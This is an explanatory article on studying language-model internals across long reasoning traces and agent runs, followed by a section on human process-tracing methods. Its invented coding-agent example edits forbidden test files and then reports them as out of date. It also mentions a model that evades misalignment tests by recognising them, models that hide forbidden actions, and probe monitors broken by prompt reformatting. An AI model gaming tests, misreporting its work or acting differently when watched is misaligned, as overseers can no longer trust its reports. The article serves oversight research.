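# Studying Model Internals Across Long Reasoning Traces and Agent Trajectories

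## What happens inside a model during a long task?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, or token. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what such a network does from the numbers it computes on the way to an output and the causal relations among them. Researchers built most of the field's methods for one short input and one prediction. Before answering, however, a reasoning model writes a reasoning trace (or chain of thought), which is text for its own later use and can run to tens of thousands of tokens. An agent, meaning a program that repeatedly calls a model and carries out the actions it requests, may take hundreds of actions on one task. The ordered record of its observations, written reasoning, actions and tool outputs is called an agent trajectory. Whether researchers can study the model's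 internals over such long runs depends first on how the model computes a single token and how much of that computation they can recover afterwards.

### From text to the next token

Models process text as tokens, usually words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their structure in the form that most interpretability work uses. A transformer looks up a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, for each token. That vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total at a token's position is the residual stream, and its value at one layer is an activation.

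Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block consists of several heads. For the token at position *i*, a head assigns a weight to every position up to and including *i*, with the weights summing to one. It then takes the activations at those positions, transforms them, and adds their weighted sum to the residual stream at *i*. The feed-forward block works on position *i* alone: it runs the activation through a small network and adds the output. Leaving out a rescaling step before each block, layer *l* computes

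$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

Positions receive information from one another only through attention, and components pass information to one another only through the residual stream, a property that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the activation at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the software samples one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next position.

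In this design, information moves up through the layers and forward along the text. Layer 20 at the five-hundredth token can use layer 19's output at the third, but layer 30's output can reach layer 1 at the next token only through the sampled token. Writing things down helps a model partly because a single pass has a fixed number of layers, and an intermediate result written as a token can enter the next pass at the first layer. Activations at earlier positions also stay available to attention for as long as those tokens remain in the context, and they may hold a good deal of information that never appeared in the text.

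### Recomputing the activations afterwards

During generation, the software keeps the vectors that attention needs from earlier positions, known as keys and values, in the KV cache, and it normally discards the cache at some point after the request. Saving every activation instead would take a lot of space. In Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, one activation occupies 5,120 bytes, so saving one per layer for each token of a 50,000-token trace would take about 8.7 gigabytes.

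Saving the activations is also unnecessary, because the saved text and the model's weights are enough to rebuild them. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that keys and values can be computed from the residual stream by fixed arithmetic. They also show that the probabilities for the next token are a deterministic function of the activations at any one layer, including the bottom one, where the residual stream holds only the token vectors. They tested six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters by removing the cache and recomputing from scratch, and got the same 30 tokens each time under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The runs were short, but the algebra does not depend on length.

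The rebuild also takes fairly little compute. An investigator feeds the prompt and the generated text back in as one input and gets the activations at all positions at once. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) put the throughput of this "prefill" mode at three to five times that of token-by-token generation. The trace doesn't change, because the model samples no new tokens.

The rebuilt numbers differ slightly from the originals. Computers round, and the rounding depends on the order of additions, which varies with the hardware and with how many other requests the server is handling. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, the other requests can even affect which sub-networks a token uses. When a model generates text afresh, these differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, and the texts then diverge.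 Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt produced 80 distinct outputs. The effect is smaller when the text is fixed. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured it at tokens where the model's top two candidates were close. Re-fed text reproduced the next token's log-probability exactly in only 2.6 to 5.7% of cases, although in nine cases out of ten the gap was below 0.048, or roughly 5% of the probability. The errors showed no bias, so averages over many tokens are largely reliable, but conclusions about a single close choice are not. When Matteson switched to software that fixes the order of arithmetic, every difference disappeared.

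Lack of access is a bigger obstacle for most researchers. Recomputation requires the model's weights and the exact tokens, and companies that sell access to closed models usually supply neither. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and users get either a summary written by a different model or nothing. Outside researchers therefore work mainly on open-weight models, and only the developer of a closed model can do this recomputation for it.

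A model's activations can be recomputed from the text and the weights, so given both, they contain no further information in the technical sense. But someone who only reads the trace doesn't do that computation, and the text has little room for the model to describe its internal state. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while one activation in Gemma 3-4B takes up more than 40,000. Much of that capacity may well encode nothing of interest, but finding out what it does encode requires methods other than reading the trace.

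### The agent loop

For an agent, the text comes from more than one author. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most others work alike. The program sends the model a prompt with instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model writes some reasoning and then either a reply or a tool call, such as a command to open a file. The program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each prompt contains the previous one in full as its beginning, so the model's input keeps growing. (Bolin and Anthropic both use "turn" for the whole stretch from a user's message to the final reply. Turn here means one cycle, from new input to the next action or reply.)

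The context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, limits this growth. Near the limit, the program performs context compaction, replacing the earlier transcript with a shorter version, usually a summary written by the model itself. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) gives 90 to 95% of the window as the usual trigger. The following run is an invented example with a window of 100,000 tokens.

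| Turn | New input | Written reasoning | Action or reply | Tokens in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request to make a failing date test pass without editing any test files | The code has to be read first | Opens the date module and its test | 6,000 |
| 2 | The two files | The module puts the day first, the test expects the month first | Swaps the order in the module | 11,000 |
| 3 | Confirmation of the edit | The change needs checking | Runs all tests | 11,500 |
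| (compaction) | Test log: the date test passes, two invoice tests now fail | | The model writes a summary, which replaces the transcript | 95,500, then 7,500 |
| 4 | The summary | The invoice tests still expect the old order | Edits the two invoice tests | 7,500 |
| 5 | Confirmation of the edit | The work is complete | Replies that the bug is fixed and that two out-of-date tests now match | 8,000 |

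The summary in this run covered the swapped order and the two failures but left out the ban on editing tests. Summaries can lose such details even when the prompt is written to preserve them. The default prompt in Anthropic's *Context editing* lists what a summary should include: the task and its constraints, the current state, important discoveries, next steps, and any preferences worth preserving. In that document's example, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to two or three thousand. The evaluation software of UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, uses a similar prompt. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) put a list of 15,000 items into a context and told Anthropic's compaction service that later questions would only concern which items were on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guessing. This test is harsher than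 ordinary work, where much of the transcript is repetitive.

Information lost in a compaction also stays lost in later summaries. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that the summary is then the agent's only record of the stretch it covers, and the next summary builds on it. The program may well keep the full log on disk, but going back to it is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that re-summarizing an 800,000-token history with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for each query.

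To recompute activations after a compaction, an investigator needs to feed in the compacted context, not the full log. In the invented run, the agent broke an instruction in turn 4 that it had received three turns earlier, but the instruction was not in the model's context for that call. If the investigator feeds in the full log, attention at turn 4 can reach the instruction, which produces activations that never occurred in the run. *RECAP* (2026) formalizes a long run as a series of segments divided by compactions, and each segment needs its own reconstruction.

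The input a model receives can differ from the saved history of the task. Anthropic's servers can clear old tool results before the prompt reaches the model, while the customer's copy of the history stays complete. Some Claude models also drop the reasoning of earlier turns from later inputs, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. A usable trajectory therefore has to include both the full history and what the model received at each call.

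### The basic tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. They collect activations from cases with and without the property, fit the classifier, and test it on cases it has not seen. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, as it chose actions on live websites. The probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and predicted whether the model would choose an action that the page did not offer, with an AUC of 0.80. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not account for how rare positives are, so a detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly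 false alarms when only one case in a thousand is real. A successful probe shows that something in the activation correlates with the property, but not that the model uses it. A flexible enough probe may also have learned the task by itself, so some researchers train probes on random labels as a control.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns candidate properties from a model's activations, whereas a probe needs a property chosen in advance. It is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training penalizes both poor reconstruction and too many active features. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active. If a feature labelled "deadline" is active at some token, the activation there resembles those found in the texts behind the label, but this doesn't establish that the model is considering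 a deadline. The reconstruction is also incomplete. Ferrando and colleagues cite estimates that the leftover error makes up 1 to 15% of the variance in activations, and it affects predictions far more than random noise does.

Activation patching tests whether a component of a model causally affects its output. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, lets the remaining layers compute, and checks whether the output changes. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, copying the output of a single feed-forward block from one prompt to another flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Such a change shows that the patched component matters to the difference between those two inputs, but it may not matter for others, and it may not act alone. A null result is also hard to interpret, because later components sometimes compensate for the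 disturbance, an effect called self-repair.

In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction, often one found by a probe, to the model's activations and observes its behaviour. When Aghzal and colleagues steered their web agent along the probe's direction, they corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. Successful steering shows that a direction can be used to change behaviour, but not whether the model uses it that way without intervention, since a large change can produce activations unlike any that occur naturally.

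A circuit, finally, is a set of components and connections that carry out a recognizable task, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence. Researchers find circuits largely by patching single connections in many variants of a template sentence. A circuit that passes its tests explains the behaviour on that template, and any wider claim needs new tests. All of these tools are hard to apply to long traces and real trajectories, partly because these have nothing like a template.

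### Content, cause and report

Researchers use different tools for three questions that are easy to confuse. They use probes and SAEs to study what a state contains, and they intervene by patching or steering to find out what it causes. To learn what the model writes about its own processing, they read its trace or its replies to questions.

In the invented run, the reply in turn 5 describes the two invoice tests as out of date. Suppose a probe on the activations just before the edit in turn 4 instead indicates the idea that changing the tests is the quickest way to a clean result. That finding is about content, and the researcher can test whether the content caused the edit by removing this direction from the activations. If the model still makes the same edit, the content was present but had no effect that the test could detect. If the model no longer makes the edit, the content was a cause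 that the reply left out.

Some omissions are to be expected because a model seems able to report very little of its internal content. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small set of representations that Claude models can put into words and a much larger amount of processing that they cannot. Models often don't write down even the part they can report. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, a readout of its activations listed "halfway" and "done", neither of which was in the prompt or the output.

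The model's explanation of the edit can also be correct without drawing on the state that produced the edit. At turn 5, the model has the text of turn 4 in its context, including the edit and the reasoning before it, and can infer a plausible motive from that text much as an outside reader would.

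## Why do methods built for a single prediction fail on long traces?

Researchers have found many circuits by comparing pairs of prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", which differ in one word. They patch activations from one run into the other to see which components shift the model's prediction between "are" and "is". This works because three assumptions hold. First, a few components at a few positions account for the behaviour (localizability). Second, everything but the one word stays the same, so researchers have a fixed baseline for comparing runs (stationarity). Third, the verb is determined at the point where the model outputs it (temporal locality).

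All three assumptions may not hold on long runs. The input changes with every token and every turn, and a plan may develop over several turns before any action reveals it. Aghzal and colleagues examined how far the assumptions hold for their web agent. Their study is one of the few to try these tools on an agent outside toy environments.

### The web agent

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and worked on tasks from Online-Mind2Web, which take place on live websites. At each step, a program listed the actions available on the page, and the model had to write one sentence of thought and then copy an action from the list. The prompt forbade, in capital letters, any action not on the list. In 300 episodes of up to ten steps each, the model produced 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them named a page element that was not on the list. For example, when the task was to find a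 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car-sales site CarMax, the model tried to type into a search field, but the list had only a "Shop" link and no search field.

These runs are short for an agent, and one sentence barely counts as a reasoning trace, so the study covers only a mild form of the problem.

Aghzal and colleagues examined the errors by applying the logit lens at the point where the model names the page element. The logit lens uses the model's unembedding matrix to turn activations from intermediate layers into word predictions. In the failed cases, the predictions from layer 21 upwards settled on generic labels such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore", and at layer 24 the prediction was often the Chinese word for "search". In the valid cases, the predictions settled on words from the actual page. In the failed cases, the model seems to have relied on a general representation of what websites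 offer instead of the list.

To find the components responsible, Aghzal and colleagues took steps on which the model had chosen a valid action and either multiplied one feed-forward block's output by ten or added noise to one attention head. Disturbing a single component never reproduced the failure. Some disturbances did produce invalid actions, but one of these turned a valid identifier into "VA R-1000000000...", whereas the natural errors were well-formed and sensible, such as "Search make, model, or keyword".

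They then tried to repair the failed steps by strengthening groups of attention heads and weakening groups of feed-forward blocks, a method that had reduced hallucinations in models that answer from retrieved documents. The best of more than forty combinations tripled the strength of every attention head in layer 22 and halved that of the feed-forward blocks in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of the invented actions but spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Because valid actions are about twice as common, this would lower the overall share of invented actions only from 32.6% to about 31.3%. Layer 22 probably helps keep the agent's actions consistent with the page, but it is a small part of the mechanism.

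Looking for the responsible input positions worked little better. Aghzal and colleagues took cases in which the model had invented a "Search" element and added noise to one part of the input at a time. Noise in the action list cut the probability of "Search" to 0.33, while noise in the task description or at the start of the element's identifier left it at 0.67 or more. The list therefore matters, as expected, since the model is instructed to copy from it. In the classic studies of factual recall, replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", so the researcher learns which words to change. Here the list could have many entries, and the result doesn't show which of their properties caused the error.

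The relevant input also differed from step to step. On half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element earlier. Noise in the list had little effect on those steps because the model could copy the element from its own action history. A researcher who tested only the list would wrongly conclude that the model did not or could not use the list on those steps.

### Pairs that don't stay paired

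Activation patching needs two runs that differ in one controlled respect. For the web agent, the natural pair was a step with a valid action and a step with an invented one, but these steps came from different pages, tasks and histories. Aghzal and colleagues therefore tried to create matched pairs. They took a step where the model had chosen a valid action, deleted that action from the list, and reran the step, hoping the model would now invent one.

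It did so in only 38% of cases. The runs also diverged immediately. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action 28% of the time, and only about half of the words found on either run's page appeared on both. After that, an activation from one run has no counterpart in the other. The coding agent in the previous section's invented example would have the same problem. If it had left the invoice tests alone, it would have opened different files and received different outputs, so a comparison at turn 5 would mix the effect of that decision with the effects of everything that followed.

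A researcher can avoid some of this by comparing runs only up to the first point where they differ. This keeps the comparison valid but limits it to a single step, so it can't show how a choice at step 2 led to a failure at step 8.

### When does the decision form?

The probe with an AUC of 0.80 read layer 18 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written its sentence of thought. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model has already committed to the error at that point, which would violate temporal locality. The result also fits a weaker reading, in which some pages and tasks make the error more likely and the probe may be detecting those rather than a decision.

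Steering gives better evidence here. Steering along this probe's direction at the end of the prompt corrected at most 41.5% of the invented actions and spoiled 10.8% of the valid ones. So something at that position contributes to the error, but much of the error may well form later.

The better-known figures, 85% of invented actions corrected and 7% of valid ones spoiled, come from a different probe. Aghzal and colleagues trained it on layer 17 at the point where the model begins to write the element's identifier, after writing its thought and the type of action. Probes at this position did well even at the lowest layer, where the model has done very little processing, so some of their signal may come from the preceding words. The intervention was still effective, and at the agent's natural error rate it would reduce the share of invented actions from 32.6% to about 9.5%. Its strength needed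 careful tuning, since doubling it corrected nothing and spoiled 97% of the valid actions.

The sample was small. The published correction rates are all consistent with a test set of 41 invented actions, so the 85% rate would mean 35 of the 41.

Aghzal and colleagues then changed the layout of the prompt. The original listed the actions in JSON, a data format full of brackets and quotation marks, and the new version used a numbered list. The tasks and the elements stayed the same. The same steering direction now corrected 58% of the invented actions. That fits 18 cases out of 31, so the true drop could be anything from roughly 7 to 48 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be zero. The probes also became much less accurate. Part of what they had learned was evidently the format, and an engineer who reformats an agent's prompt, which happens all the time, could disable a monitor without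 noticing. (Internal directions can also shift in the course of a single run.)

They learned even less from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They took an existing one for this model, with 131,072 features, and looked for the features that differed most between failed and valid steps at layer 27. The top ten mostly promoted words unrelated to the errors. They attribute this to the SAE's training on ordinary text, where concepts such as tracking a goal or selecting a tool seldom occur in the form they take in an agent. This is plausible, but they tried only one SAE at one layer, and a feature can matter without promoting a recognizable word.

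The researchers could predict the failure and prevent most of it, but could not explain it. An explanation would also have been hard to check, because there are no benchmarks with agreed answers for agents, as there are for circuits. Building one would require an environment, a large set of runs and a known cause for each failure.

### The cost of looking everywhere

A researcher with no idea where to look can try to examine everything. For a short sentence this is quite feasible. Take a model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, each stored in two bytes. One activation per layer then requires

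$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes}$$

for each token, or about 1.3 megabytes. A trace of 100,000 tokens needs 131 gigabytes. That is a nuisance, but it fits on an ordinary disk, and since an investigator can recompute activations from the text, few projects have to store them all.

The number of attention weights grows faster, because a head assigns one from each token to itself and to every earlier token. A text of *n* tokens therefore has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 weights per head, or about 5 billion at 100,000 tokens. If each of the 80 layers has 64 heads, which is common at this width, the model computes about 26 trillion weights, which would fill 51 terabytes at two bytes each. The software that runs models avoids storing them all by computing them in small blocks and discarding them. A researcher who wants to know which earlier tokens a head attended to therefore has to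 pick the heads and positions first.

| | 15-token sentence | 100,000-token trace |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, one per layer and token | 20 megabytes | 131 gigabytes |
| Token pairs for one attention head | 120 | 5 billion |
| Places to patch, one per layer and token | 1,200 | 8 million |

The exhaustive approach is least practical for patching, because each of the 8 million places needs its own run of the model. At one second per run, which is optimistic for a text of this length, testing them all would take about three months for one trace and one question. These tests would also find only causes that act alone. The web agent could get an element's name from the list or from its history, so disturbing only one of these sources may change nothing. Testing every pair of places at the same speed would take about a million years.

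The table leaves out the extra computation needed to measure a patch's effect in a long trace. In the sentence about the keys, a researcher measures the effect on the next word. In a long trace, the outcome of interest may come 50,000 tokens after the patch, and the model samples each of those tokens, so the researcher has to generate the rest of the trace many times with the patch and many times without it.

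Gradient-based approximations can estimate the effects of many patches from a couple of passes, which avoids much of the computation. The results are only estimates, though, and these methods also start from a particular output at a particular position, so the researcher needs to know which token of the trace to explain.

### Two teams change their priorities

By the time of the web-agent study, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, one of the largest groups in the field, had already given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team announced that it would work on specific safety problems and judge its methods by whether they helped. One reason was that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, complex environments, agents and long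 chains of thought. The team also named obstacles to full reverse-engineering: sampling, repeated turns and tool calls make the algorithm to be explained much more complicated, SAEs leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing, and self-repair makes the results of interventions harder to interpret.

The team's own results with SAEs strongly influenced its approach. It had spent much of 2024 improving them, judging progress mostly by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. In practical tests, SAE-based probes generally did not hold up better on unfamiliar data, although the team had predicted they would. It still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When the question is already clear, it now prefers to build a dataset for that question and start with the simplest tools, including reading the chain of thought.

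Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognized that they were tests. When researchers steered the model away from that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They got the steering direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The researchers didn't need a full account of how the model recognizes a test. The example favours simple methods, though, because they knew in advance which property they wanted to suppress. An investigator trying to explain a failure at the end of a thousand-turn trajectory often doesn't know which property to look for.

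Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift from the long-term goal of fully understanding networks to work that should affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words, tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, and doing basic research on how models think and generalize.

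Lindsey puts more weight on rising demand than Google DeepMind, which stressed disappointing methods. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide, inspecting activations directly becomes more urgent. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey notes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision.

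Those are questions about long agent runs, where the standard assumptions are weakest. Both teams no longer require a complete explanation, which makes the work more manageable, but researchers who want to explain even part of a long run still have to deal with missing baselines and scattered causes.

### The case for full reverse-engineering

Neither announcement proves that the original goal is unattainable. Google DeepMind describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several, does not call for it to stop, and asks that people judge it by the same practical results as everything else. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had said more bluntly in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version was probably dead.

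Some critics object to judging everything by practical results. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader argues that the most important discoveries rarely come with a forecast of their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have given one. Another replies that most progress comes from incremental work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that because interpretability research is expensive, making it compete with cheaper methods that ignore the model's internals will favor projects that improve a score, whether or not they improve understanding. In the web-agent study, for example, steering improved the score a great deal, but the cause of the errors remained unknown.

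The strongest new evidence for the ambitious programme comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that most researchers were largely mistaken to assume that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they run short of space. That assumption, known as superposition, was the main reason to build SAEs. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's output) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

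On this account, much of the apparent muddle comes from neurons that start responding to things associated with what they first detected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on where one sets the threshold for a single job.

If it holds, researchers could study a network's own neurons without the reconstruction error of an SAE, which would remove one of Google DeepMind's objections. It would help less with long traces, because a dictionary of neurons doesn't identify which of them, at which of 100,000 tokens, led to a particular action. The web agent's errors were hard to explain partly because their causes were spread over many components and changed from step to step, which can happen even when the components are clearly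 labelled.

The hypothesis also needs testing on harder material. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes trying prompts whose patterns a model has to learn on the spot, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safety training. An agent's context often contains both system prompts and patterns the model has to learn on the spot. The post's suggested standard for any explanation of this kind is that it should predict the model's behaviour better than a person could by just reading the prompt.

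## How have psychologists traced human thinking step by step?

When someone spends twenty minutes on a hard puzzle, an experimenter who records only the answer and the total time learns little about how they reached that answer. Psychologists therefore collect observations while the person is working. They can't observe the thinking directly, so they record something that depends on it, such as speech, gaze or blood flow in the brain. To infer the steps from the record, they need a theory of how the two are related.

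### Protocol analysis

In the 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began writing computer programs meant to solve problems the way people do. They treated such a program as a theory of one individual in one kind of situation (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958). The theory predicts which problems that individual will solve and how long each will take. Final answers are a weak test of such a theory, since very different programs can reach the same answer. Newell and Simon got a stronger test by asking people to think aloud and comparing the transcript, called a protocol, with the program's steps.

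One of their puzzles was a sum in which each letter stands for a different digit. The solver learns at the start that D is 5.

```
column    6 5 4 3 2 1

          D O N A L D
        + G E R A L D
        -------------
          R O B E R T
```

*Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) describes a procedure for recording a person thinking aloud. The experimenter asks the person to talk constantly and say whatever comes to mind, however trivial or fragmentary. If the person falls silent for more than a moment, the experimenter says "please talk". A tape recorder runs throughout, and the experimenter notes the time whenever the person writes something down.

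The analyst then cuts the transcript into segments that each deal with a single topic. As a rule, a segment has one verb, stays within one sentence, and mentions at most one letter or carry and one value. Pauses and falling intonation also help to mark the boundaries. Most segments are short phrases, so the record has a resolution of a second or a few seconds. (Researchers who study a model's reasoning trace also have to choose units.)

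To code the segments, the analyst needs a problem space, which is a list of what the person could know about the task and of the operations that produce new knowledge. In this puzzle, for example, the person could know that a letter equals a certain digit or that it is odd. The main operation is processing a column, which means working out what follows from it. Other operations include assigning a value to a letter, listing its possible values, and testing whether a digit is allowed. The knowledge state is everything the person knows at a given moment.

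Here are some early lines from one solver, known as S3, with a simplified version of the coding:

| Lines | What S3 said | Operation | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | "looking at the two D's", "each D is 5", "therefore, T is zero" | Process column 1 | T is 0, and 1 carries into column 2 |
| 10–11 | Asks whether there are any other T's, and finds none | Look for another column with a T | None |
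| 14–19 | Mentions the A's, the L's and "this R" | Choose a letter to work on | The goal is now to find R |
| 20–22 | "2 L's equal an R", "I'm carrying a 1", "R has to be an odd number" | Process column 2 | R is odd |
| 23–25 | Explains why R is odd | Process column 2 again | R is odd |

The coding already involves some interpretation. From line 7 onwards, the knowledge state includes the carry, but S3 first mentions it in line 21. The analyst assumes S3 worked it out along with T. In line 24, S3 says that any two numbers add up to an even number. This is false, so the analyst has to take it as a remark about adding a number to itself.

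The analyst then draws the person's path as a problem behavior graph, with knowledge states as points and operations as the lines between them. When the person returns to an earlier state, the analyst starts a new row.

```
D is 5 --column 1--> T is 0, carry 1 --column 2--> R is odd
                            |
                            +---------column 2--> R is odd
```

The program used for comparison is a production system, an ordered list of if–then rules. At each step, the computer applies the first rule whose condition fits the current knowledge state. In Waterman and Newell's simplified fragment, one rule says that when a letter's value is known, the program should find a column containing that letter and process it. Starting from D = 5, the program processes column 1 and gets T = 0 and a carry of 1. It then applies the same rule to T but finds no other column containing that letter.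 Using other rules, it selects R, finds it in column 2 and derives that R is odd. The program's steps match S3's up to line 22, but it would need more rules to reproduce S3's second pass through column 2. The match is only weak evidence for the theory, because the analyst wrote the rules to fit this person's protocol. A better test would be to predict a part of the session that the analyst had not used when writing the rules.

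Coding by hand is slow and depends on the analyst's judgement, so Waterman and Newell wrote a program, PAS-I, to do part of it. The program assumes that every piece of knowledge came from an earlier operation, and it fills in the operations that the person didn't mention. Suppose a solver says that R is 7. The solver could have guessed that L is 3 and processed column 2, where 3 + 3 plus the carry makes 7, or could have had G = 2 and processed column 6, where 5 + 2 makes 7. PAS-I chooses the explanation whose inputs agree best with what the solver already knew. Waterman and Newell had not yet examined whether a different path could fit the same words equally well.

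### What people can report

Protocol analysis also needs a theory of how people produce their reports. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed that people thinking aloud can report the information they are attending to, which they hold in short-term memory. They distinguished three levels of verbalization by how much extra processing a person does before speaking.

At Level 1, the person says something already in verbal form, such as "T is zero". At Level 2, the person has to put into words information that is in some other form, such as an image. S3's remark about having "a 5 over the other side" may be an example, if S3 was picturing the layout of the sum. At Level 3, the person has to select information, infer it or pay attention to something they would otherwise ignore. Ericsson and Simon give the example of drivers who must report every traffic hazard they notice,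 and so have to keep checking whether what they see counts as one. Asking S3 why they started with the D's would also require Level 3, since S3 may never have considered the reason. On this theory, talking changes the course of thinking only when the instructions require information that the person would not otherwise have attended to.

The timing of a report matters too. People give concurrent reports while they work and retrospective reports afterwards. A person who has just finished a single problem may still remember many of the steps. After a long series of problems, however, people remember individual trials poorly, and some steps have become automatic and leave little to remember. Experimenters often then ask a general question, such as "How did you do these tasks?", and the person may answer by piecing together a typical method from a few remembered cases.

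Ericsson and Simon treated what people say about their own minds as behaviour that a theory has to explain, like an eye movement or a delay, so researchers do not have to assume it is true. People asked whether they used subgoals could say yes without remembering anything about the solution, so that answer proves little. But if they immediately name specific subgoals that fit the problem and their other behaviour, the answer is harder to explain unless they had stored those subgoals in memory. Critics have still questioned whether talking alters the process and whether the reports are accurate, two problems that Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) call reactivity and nonveridicality.

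### Search, gaze and movement

Other techniques don't rely on speech. Psychologists who study choices often use an information board, a table in which the entries are hidden. The rows might be apartments and the columns their rent, size and distance from work. In early versions, people took cards out of envelopes to read the entries. In Mouselab, a computer version from the 1980s, a box opens when the mouse pointer enters it and closes when the pointer leaves. The software records which boxes the person opened, in what order and for how long.

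From the order, researchers infer how the person compares the options. Someone who weighs up each apartment as a whole will tend to move along the rows, while someone who first looks for a low rent will move down a column. A common index counts the moves within a row, $r$, and the moves within a column, $c$:

$$\text{search index} = \frac{r - c}{r + c}.$$

The index runs from −1, for a search entirely by column, to +1, for a search entirely by row. Suppose a person opens the rents of apartments A, B and C and then the size and distance of B. The sequence has two moves within a column and one within a row, and the move from C's rent to B's size counts as neither, so the index is −1/3. The order suggests that the person used rent to narrow the choice to B and then checked B's size and distance. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson found in Mouselab that people under severe time pressure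 spent less time on each box, opened fewer boxes and searched more by column.

Moving a mouse takes more effort than moving the eyes, which may change how people search. With an eye tracker, all the information can stay visible. A camera records the eyes, typically 60 to 1,000 times a second, and software divides the recording into fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot, usually for a few tenths of a second, and the rapid jumps between them. Researchers infer that people are processing what they look at. This is often true, but people can also look at one thing while thinking about another. Eye movements can also supplement a protocol. Waterman and Newell cite a 1968 thesis by Winikoff that used them to help analyse puzzles like DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT.

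In mouse tracking, software records the pointer's position every 10 to 20 milliseconds as a person moves it towards one of two answers, usually in the top corners of the screen. Michael Spivey and colleagues asked people to click on the picture that matched a spoken word. When the word was "candle" and the other picture showed candy, the pointer's path bent further towards the wrong picture than when the two names sounded different. Spivey's team inferred that both words were active for a while and competed. A curved average path can also come from combining straight paths with a few that were corrected late, so researchers need to look at the individual paths too.

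### Response times

A response time is a single number for a whole trial, so some psychologists don't count it as process tracing. But researchers can infer something about the steps by comparing response times across carefully chosen conditions. In the 1860s, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders timed people on two tasks that seemed to differ by one mental operation and took the difference in time as the duration of that operation. This assumes that adding an operation leaves all the others unchanged.

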